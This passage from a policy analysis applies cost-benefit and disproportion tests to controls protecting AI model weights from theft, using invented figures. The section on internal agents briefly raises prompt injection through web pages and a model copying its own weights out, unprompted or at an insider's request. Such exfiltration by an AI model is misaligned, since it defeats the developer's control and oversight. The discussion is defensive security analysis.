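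Secrecy could also be dangerous. Workers at the Oak Ridge plant were storing uranium solutions in quantities that might have started a chain reaction. They did not know that water slows neutrons, which reduces the amount of uranium needed to start one. Feynman insisted that the plant's staff had to understand the physics to handle the material safely, and the Army relented.

Klaus Fuchs, Theodore Hall and David Greenglass all passed information from Los Alamos to the Soviet Union. Free discussion there may have helped them learn more, but Fuchs worked on the plutonium bomb's implosion design himself, so compartmentalization would not have kept it from him.

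The problems Feynman described arose because people did not understand their own work. A copy-resistant interface need not prevent that understanding, since researchers can know a model's design and discuss its results with anyone in the company without being able to copy its weights. His account is therefore a stronger warning against compartmentalizing information than against using such interfaces.

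### Evidence from modern laboratories

After the anthrax letters of 2001, new American laws required federal security checks for people working with certain dangerous germs, and stricter controls on the laboratories. In a 2010 article in *PNAS*, Dias and colleagues compared publications from before and after the laws. Research on anthrax and Ebola continued to grow and attract new scientists, but each paper cost roughly two to five times as much in research funding. The laws cannot explain the whole increase, because biodefence budgets rose sharply at the same time and new money often takes years to produce papers. Still, the result suggests that a developer should not assume restricting access to weights will slow research by only a few per cent, particularly if it imposes vetting, physical controls and record-keeping together.

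AI companies have published nothing comparable. In August 2026 an OpenAI executive moved a quarter of the company's production engineers onto security infrastructure, according to a person quoted in The Indian Express's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years*, but that work covers much more than access to weights. The article also reported that anyone with access to OpenAI's code could see technical details of many projects, so properly compartmentalizing it would change the way many people work. *Closing the AI Security Gap* suggests that companies survey staff about how tighter controls would affect their work, which would at least show where delays were likely to be worst.

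### When most of the users are programs

A list of trusted people no longer describes well who can reach a file, because software agents do much of the engineering. According to Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why*, Anthropic has reported about 30,000 agents running at a time on its main internal platform, and Claude writes over 80% of the company's code.

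An AI agent works through an account with either its own permissions or an employee's. If the agent has wider permissions than the person instructing it, someone who is not on the access list can ask it to fetch what they cannot open themselves. An employee on the list may start dozens of agents, which can start others, so a list of 50 people might cover thousands of programs that nobody has vetted. Any of these agents could read a web page or software package containing hidden instructions from an attacker.

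Insiders can use AI agents to search for secrets. In the OpenAI case, prosecutors allege that Alfozan repeatedly asked Codex, the company's coding agent, for details of its meetings with a Saudi ministry and a Saudi AI company, according to Antena 3's *Un inginer saudit de la OpenAI a înregistrat în secret ședințele companiei*. It is unclear whether Codex gave him anything he could not have found himself. Transformer raised a worse possibility, that an insider could make a well-behaved model steal its own weights and hand them over. A model might also try to copy itself out without being asked.

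For access controls to cover AI agents, a developer would have to give each agent its own identity and only the permissions that are justified for both the task and the person who assigned it. The permissions should expire when the task ends, and the logs should name both the agent and the person. The developer also needs an inventory of its internal models and the systems each can reach, as *Closing the AI Security Gap* recommends.

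Limits on outgoing data have to apply to all agents combined. Under RAND's SL3 limit for one server, copying a model the size of DeepSeek-R1 would take centuries. If each of 30,000 agents had its own limit of that size, together they could copy the model in under five days.

Human approval cannot be the main control on agents' access. If each of the 30,000 agents made one request a day and each review took ten minutes, the reviews would take 5,000 hours a day, the work of more than 600 full-time staff. Agents therefore need narrow access by default, with human review kept for the rare tasks that involve reading or moving weights.

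Restricting agents' access to weights may be one of the less burdensome restrictions, because agents do not resent losing access or resign over it, and most coding tasks do not involve the weights. The burden comes from tasks that fail because an agent lacks a permission, and from the engineering needed to define permissions finely enough.

### Vetting by nationality

Ding is a Chinese national and Alfozan a Saudi national, and both had permanent residency in the United States. Cases like theirs lead some people to propose barring people of certain nationalities from accessing weights. The argument is that some governments recruit their citizens abroad or threaten their relatives at home, which gives those governments a hold over people regardless of their character.

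The objection to excluding researchers by national origin is that nearly everyone excluded would be innocent. American law generally forbids employers to discriminate by national origin, though export rules can require a licence before a foreigner sees certain technology. The Justice Department ended its China Initiative, a programme against Chinese espionage, in 2022 after complaints that it treated scientists of Chinese origin as suspects. AI developers also depend heavily on researchers born abroad.

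Nationality is also a crude guide to risk. None of the three Los Alamos spies was a Soviet citizen. Hall and Greenglass were born in New York, and Fuchs was a naturalised Briton who had passed British vetting despite his communist past.

Suppose 1,000 people can read a model's weights, and 100 of them come from a country that recruits spies aggressively. If each of those 100 is ten times as likely to steal the weights as each of the others, barring them all would remove about half the risk. An interface that stopped 90% of thefts, whoever attempted them, would reduce the risk more and exclude nobody from the research. A developer should therefore use interfaces first and reserve deeper checks for the few people who must still read the weights. Those checks should cover each person's circumstances, such as undisclosed employers or threats to family, and should be repeated, because neither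 a passport nor a clean record at hiring would have been enough to predict what Ding did later.

### Safety researchers who need access

Strict limits could also keep out people who look for a model's faults. Safety researchers often study versions without the usual refusals, or versions trained to misbehave, to learn what a model could do at its worst. These versions are among the most dangerous to lose, so a developer has the most reason to restrict the models that safety researchers most need.

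Restrictions make research even harder for outsiders. Sending them copies of the weights lets them run any experiment, but Meta's leak shows how quickly one recipient can end everyone's control over the weights. An interface is safer because the developer can withdraw it, but the developer also decides which experiments it allows and may not have thought of the one that would expose a problem. The developer could instead let outsiders submit their own code to run alongside the weights, with limits on the output they receive, or have them work at its offices. Both arrangements need staff to check the code and the results.

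A developer could also use security as an excuse to exclude its critics. A regulator could make this harder by requiring the developer to give safety researchers the same access as product teams doing similar work, and to record its reason whenever it refuses access to an outsider. The developer would still have some discretion, because only its staff may know whether an experiment could leak the weights.

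Compartmentalising research is also dangerous if it hides a model's behaviour from people who would have raised the alarm, much as secrecy at Oak Ridge hid the risk of a chain reaction from the workers handling the uranium. A developer can limit access to the weights to a few dozen people and still tell its whole research staff what the model did in testing.

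## What the test decides for the three controls

Applying the gross disproportion test to all three controls requires an estimate of how much each one lowers the chance of theft. Nobody has published such an estimate for an AI company. Incident records, penetration tests and expert judgement each help a little in making one.

### How much a control lowers the risk

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that no theft of model weights had been publicly confirmed as of December 2025. Intruders have broken into other systems at AI companies, such as Microsoft's email, but we can't tell from those breaches how often an intruder would have reached the weights.

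A record with no thefts is weak evidence that the risk of theft is low. If five developers each held weights worth stealing for three years (15 company-years) and each faced a 10% yearly chance of theft, there would be about a 21% chance of no thefts at all. By the usual 95% standard, that record could not rule out a yearly chance as high as 18%, even if the companies had noticed every theft. To detect whether a control reduced the yearly chance from 10% to 8%, an analyst would need roughly 3,000 company-years of records with the control and as many without it.

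In a penetration test, the developer hires a team to try to steal the weights. Such a test is better at exposing a bad control than at measuring how well a good one works. *Terrorism Risks and Cost-Benefit Analysis of Aviation Security* (Stewart and Mueller, 2013) describes trials in which trained attackers rushed an open cockpit door, and crew members who blocked the way without equipment did not perform satisfactorily. The trials revealed this weakness but didn't show how often hijackers would try. Penetration tests also tend to include few attempts. If a team reached the weights in five of ten attempts before a control was added and two of ten afterwards, luck could easily explain the difference.

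Experts have to fill the remaining gaps with estimates, and they disagree even about familiar controls. One estimate put an airport checkpoint's chance of stopping a hijacker at about 50%, while a former employee of the screening agency put it at 75% to 85%. AI developers tend to avoid numbers. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one company's promise that its controls would make theft "extremely difficult" and scores the company at zero for measurable containment targets.

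The effect of a control also depends on what thieves do after it stops them. Mueller argues in *Assessing Measures Designed to Protect the Homeland* that protecting one target from terrorists often achieves little because they can attack another of similar value. He assumes that targets are almost unlimited, but only a few companies hold frontier weights, so a government could require all of them to improve their defences. If one developer acts alone, though, a thief may steal a similar model from its rival. The first developer still protects its own $2bn, but outsiders are no safer. If half of the thieves it stopped did this, outsiders would get half the benefit the developer had calculated.

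### Each control judged alone

The invented developer starts with a 10% yearly chance of theft. A theft would cost the developer $2bn and outsiders an expected $10bn. In this example, a two-person rule alone would lower the yearly chance to 8%, restricted access alone to 7%, and an air gap alone to 4%.

Restricted access removes 3 percentage points of risk, which is worth $300m a year to outsiders and $60m to the developer. It costs $600m, so its net cost after the developer's own benefit is $540m, or 1.8 times the benefit to outsiders.

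| Control | Yearly cost | Developer's saving | Benefit to outsiders | Ratio of net cost to benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-person rule | $50m | $40m | $200m | 0.05 |
| Restricted access | $600m | $60m | $300m | 1.8 |
| Air gap | $3,000m | $120m | $600m | 4.8 |

*All figures are invented.*

The air gap costs far more than the $700m one in the earlier example. It isolates all of the developer's research, costs $1bn a year for buildings, equipment and staff, and slows $5bn worth of research by 40%. If the developer could get the same protection for $700m, the ratio would be just under 1 and even a plain balance would require the air gap.

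The developer may refuse a control only if the ratio is above the disproportion factor.

| Control | Factor of 1 | Factor of 2 | Factor of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-person rule | Must adopt | Must adopt | Must adopt |
| Restricted access | May refuse | Must adopt | Must adopt |
| Air gap | May refuse | May refuse | Must adopt |

The test requires a different set of controls at each disproportion factor. These controls cost $50m a year at a factor of 1, $650m at a factor of 2 and $3.65bn at a factor of 10. Leaving out the developer's own savings would not change which controls are required at any of these factors.

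### Why the order matters

Those verdicts contain a mistake because they count some thefts more than once. Judged separately, the three controls appear to remove 2, 3 and 6 percentage points of risk, which adds up to 11, but the developer had only 10 to begin with. The total is too high because more than one control would stop some of the same thefts.

A better calculation adds the controls one at a time. Suppose the two-person rule removes 20% of whatever risk remains, restricted access 30% and the air gap 60%. Adding them from cheapest to most expensive lowers the chance of theft from 10% to 8%, then to 5.6%, then to 2.24%.

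| Control | Points removed | Benefit to outsiders | Net cost | Ratio in turn | Ratio alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-person rule | 2.0 | $200m | $10m | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Restricted access | 2.4 | $240m | $552m | 2.3 | 1.8 |
| Air gap | 3.36 | $336m | $2,933m | 8.7 | 4.8 |

*All figures are invented.*

Restricted access now fails at a factor of 2. The air gap still passes at 10, but only just. (At a factor of 2 the developer would already have refused restricted access, so the air gap would start from 8% instead of 5.6%. Its ratio would be about 6, and the developer could still refuse it.)

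If outsiders would lose $5bn from a theft instead of $10bn, the result for the air gap also depends on the order in which the controls are assessed. At a factor of 10, it passes if assessed alone, with a ratio of 9.6, but fails if assessed last, when the ratio rises to about 17.

The same problem arises in ordinary safety work. The UK Onshore Pipeline Operators' Association (UKOPA) recommends a factor of 10 unless a company has already set its own. UKOPA's *Application of Cost Benefit Analysis to Demonstrate ALARP* (2026) includes a fictional example of a suburban gas pipeline. Extra patrols have a ratio of 4.1 and protective slabs over the pipe 3.4, so each would be required on its own. UKOPA says a combination may be appropriate but doesn't calculate one. If each measure removes the same share of whatever risk remains, slabs added after patrols have a ratio of about 8.6, so the operator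 must do both. But patrols added after slabs have a ratio of about 23, so the operator can stop at the slabs.

A company could exploit this by choosing the order that lets it refuse the most expensive control. But starting with the cheap measures is also normal. Mueller and Stewart (2011) note in *Balancing the Risks, Benefits, and Costs of Homeland Security* that people put up a warning sign at a dangerous bend before they rebuild the road.

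When the order changes the answer, Oil & Gas UK suggests also considering how certain each measure's effect is and whether it prevents the hazard or only limits the damage. HSE prefers engineered controls, which would favour putting the air gap first. In that order, the ratios would be 4.8 for the air gap, 4.8 for restricted access and 0.7 for the two-person rule. The two-person rule therefore passes at every factor wherever it comes in the sequence.

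Judging controls as a package gives another result. The two-person rule and restricted access together cost $650m and remove 4.4 points, for a ratio of 1.3. With a factor of 2, the test would require the pair, although it would not require restricted access as an addition to the two-person rule. The pair passes only because the two-person rule is good enough value to offset the poor value of restricted access. A regulator should accept a combined ratio only when the controls depend on each other to work, as in the earlier example of hacking and bribery. Otherwise it should start with the control that has the lowest ratio and test each further control as an addition.

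The fixed percentages also assume that each control works equally well whatever else is in place, but a control may work better or worse alongside others. Stewart and Mueller point out that better airport screening could keep guns off aircraft and so make air marshals more effective. Similarly, a limit on outgoing data might make access limits on model weights more valuable, because a thief with a stolen account would need more time to get the file out.

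Controls can also share a weakness, and an analyst who overlooks this will overestimate the existing defences and undervalue the next one. Stewart and Mueller assumed that 11 layers of security before boarding each had an independent 10% chance of stopping a hijacker, which gives a combined chance of 69%. If the same mistake defeated all 11, the combined chance would be only 10%, and a barrier in front of the cockpit door would add about 14 percentage points of protection instead of 5.

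### Solving for the point where the answer changes

Mueller and Stewart used *break-even analysis* to judge counter-terrorism spending without estimating how often terrorists would attack. They calculated how frequent attacks would have to be for the spending to be worthwhile:

**break-even number of attacks a year = yearly cost ÷ (loss per attack × share of risk removed)**

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, American governments increased domestic security spending by about $75bn a year. Mueller and Stewart assumed that this removed 45% of the risk. For attacks that each did $100m of damage, the increase was worthwhile only if there would otherwise have been at least 1,667 successful attacks a year, or more than four a day. They concluded that most of the money was wasted.

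The result depends heavily on the assumed loss. For a nuclear explosion in New York costing $5tn, the break-even rate was one attack in 30 years. Mueller and Stewart replied that anyone worried about such an attack should spend the money specifically on preventing nuclear terrorism.

In their 2013 article, they used the method to compare individual controls. They assumed that crashing a hijacked airliner into a building would cost $50bn and that existing security already stopped 93% of attempts.

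| Added control | Yearly cost | Extra attempts stopped | Break-even rate of otherwise successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barrier in front of the cockpit door | $13.5m | 5 in 100 | One in 200 years |
| Armed pilots | $22m | 2 in 100 | One in 50 years |
| Air marshals | $1,200m | 1 in 100 | 2.4 a year |

Air marshals look like poor value because justifying their cost would take two large attacks a year, far more than anyone has seen. Their value also depends on which measures are already in place. If airlines had the barriers and twice as many armed pilots, reversing $900m a year in cuts to the marshals' budget would stop only one more attempt in 1,000.

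These figures come from a plain balance of costs and benefits. With a disproportion factor of 10, air marshals would need to face only about one such attack every four years to be justified, a rate that is still high but no longer absurd. Stewart and Mueller also argued that most terrorists plan poorly and adapt badly. An intelligence agency trying to steal model weights would probably adapt much better, so a break-even figure for weights needs more allowance for thieves who change their methods.

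For model weights, the same method gives a switching value for the harm to outsiders:

**break-even harm = (cost − developer's saving) ÷ (disproportion factor × cut in the chance of theft)**

If the air gap is added last and the factor is 10, the break-even harm is $2,933m divided by (10 × 3.36%), or about $8.7bn. The next table gives the break-even harm for all three controls, with each one added to those above it.

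| Control | Factor of 1 | Factor of 2 | Factor of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-person rule | $0.5bn | $0.25bn | $0.05bn |
| Restricted access | $23bn | $11.5bn | $2.3bn |
| Air gap | $87bn | $44bn | $8.7bn |

*All figures are invented.*

At a factor of 10, the threshold for requiring the air gap is $8.7bn of expected harm per theft, or 870 deaths valued at $10m each. The invented scenario assumes 1,000 deaths. Nobody can estimate the harm from a theft precisely enough to distinguish 870 deaths from 1,000.

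The test can also be solved for the starting chance of theft instead. If the air gap is assessed after the other two controls, with a disproportion factor of 10, it passes when that chance is above about 8.8% a year. The invented developer's chance is only slightly higher, at 10%, and a record of no thefts in 15 company-years is too little data to distinguish between the two figures.

Solving for the effect a control would need to justify its cost can show that a missing estimate of its actual effect doesn't matter. The air gap costs $3bn, so it would have to remove 25 percentage points of risk at a factor of 1, and almost 14 at a factor of 2. The developer faces only 10 points of risk, so at those factors it could refuse the air gap even if isolation stopped every theft, and it would not need to hire a team to measure how well isolation works.

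Mueller and Stewart also used insurance prices to estimate the chance of an attack. In 2009 the median premium for terrorism cover on a $303m property was $9,541, which implied that insurers put the yearly chance of an attack on it below 1 in 30,000. A government scheme shared the insurers' losses, so the true chance may have been higher. A market in insurance against weight theft could eventually provide a similar check on developers' estimates.

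### What the rival rules would decide

The comparison below adds controls from cheapest to most expensive. It separately lists the narrow two-person rule for bulk copies and new grants of access, which removed 1.5 points of risk in the earlier example.

| Control | Firm's own optimum | Factor of 1 | Factor of 2 | Factor of 10 | Fixed at SL3 | Fixed at SL5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow two-person rule, $0.5m | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
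| Full two-person rule, $50m | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Perhaps | Yes |
| Restricted access, $600m | No | No | No | Yes | In a milder form | Yes |
| Air gap, $3bn | No | No | No | Yes | No | Yes |

*All costs are invented. The SL3 and SL5 columns are a reading of RAND's 2024 benchmarks.*

Every approach requires the narrow two-person rule, even one that considers only the developer's own interest, because the rule saves the developer $30m a year in expected losses. A developer without it would have trouble defending itself under any of these approaches. The result for the full two-person rule depends on whether an approach counts only the developer's losses or everyone's.

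A factor of 10 and a fixed SL5 standard require the same controls. The factor requires the air gap because the invented cost is less than 10 times the invented benefit. If outsiders' losses turned out to be half as large, a developer could refuse the air gap under the factor, but would still have to build it under SL5, which requires isolation whatever it costs.

The full set of controls costs $3.65bn a year and prevents about $930m of expected loss to the developer and everyone else. A supporter of the plain balance would call the difference waste, but a regulator with a fixed limit on risk might find the same controls inadequate. All three together leave the chance of theft at 2.24%, above the 2% limit in the earlier example. Under that limit, the developer would have to add more protection, despite already spending almost four times what the existing protection is worth on a plain balance.

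### Which answers are reliable

One way to judge the verdicts is to vary one input at a time by HSE's threefold margin for uncertainty, in the least favourable direction, and see whether the verdict changes. The inputs are the cost, the harm to outsiders, the starting chance of theft and the control's effect.

| Control | Factor of 1 | Factor of 2 | Factor of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-person rule | Must adopt: holds | Must adopt: holds | Must adopt: holds |
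| Restricted access | May refuse: can change | May refuse: can change | Must adopt: holds |
| Air gap | May refuse: holds | May refuse: can change | Must adopt: can change |

The verdict on the two-person rule is the most reliable of the three. Two threefold errors at once could raise its ratio to about 2, still far below 10. The low ratio is mainly due to the rule's narrow scope. If the developer already had the other two controls, restricted access and an air gap, extending approval from bulk copies to every direct reading of the weights would have a ratio of about 3.3. A regulator could confidently require approval for bulk copying and new access, but it would have a weaker case for the wider rule at such a developer.

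The result for restricted access at a factor of 10 is also fairly secure, since the control passes as long as a theft would cost outsiders more than $2.3bn. At a factor of 2, the result mostly reflects the assumptions, since the control narrowly passes when judged alone and narrowly fails when judged after another control.

At a factor of 10, the verdict on the air gap is equally sensitive to the estimates. It changes if the harm is 13% lower, the cost is 15% higher, or the control removes 2.9 points of risk instead of 3.36. An analyst could get whichever answer they wanted with reasonable estimates.

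Better cost estimates could do more than further argument about epidemics to settle whether an air gap is required. If the developer had only the two-person rule in place, a plain balance would require an air gap that cost less than about $580m a year, and a factor of 2 would require one that cost less than about $1.06bn. Most of the estimated $3bn cost is lost research time, which a trial with one team could help to measure. If the air gap slowed research by 1% instead of 40%, it would cost about $1.05bn and would just be required at a factor of 2. A plain balance would not require it even with no slowdown, because the buildings, equipment and staff alone cost $1bn.

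Regulators already have ways to handle close results. ONR describes the test as primarily qualitative and asks what more the dutyholder could do and why it shouldn't do it. UKOPA treats a ratio of 10.1 against a factor of 10 as borderline and tells the operator to check that its assumptions are cautious before rejecting the measure.

Ireland's energy regulator has a more explicit rule, which UKOPA also describes. A company cannot refuse a measure with a ratio below 2, and it needs a robust justification to refuse one with a ratio between 2 and 10. The invented developer would therefore have to adopt the two-person rule, and would need a robust justification to refuse either restricted access, at 2.3, or the air gap, at 8.7. To refuse the air gap, it would need evidence that isolation would slow its research as much as it claimed, and that a cheaper control, such as a narrow link, would stop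 most of the same thefts.
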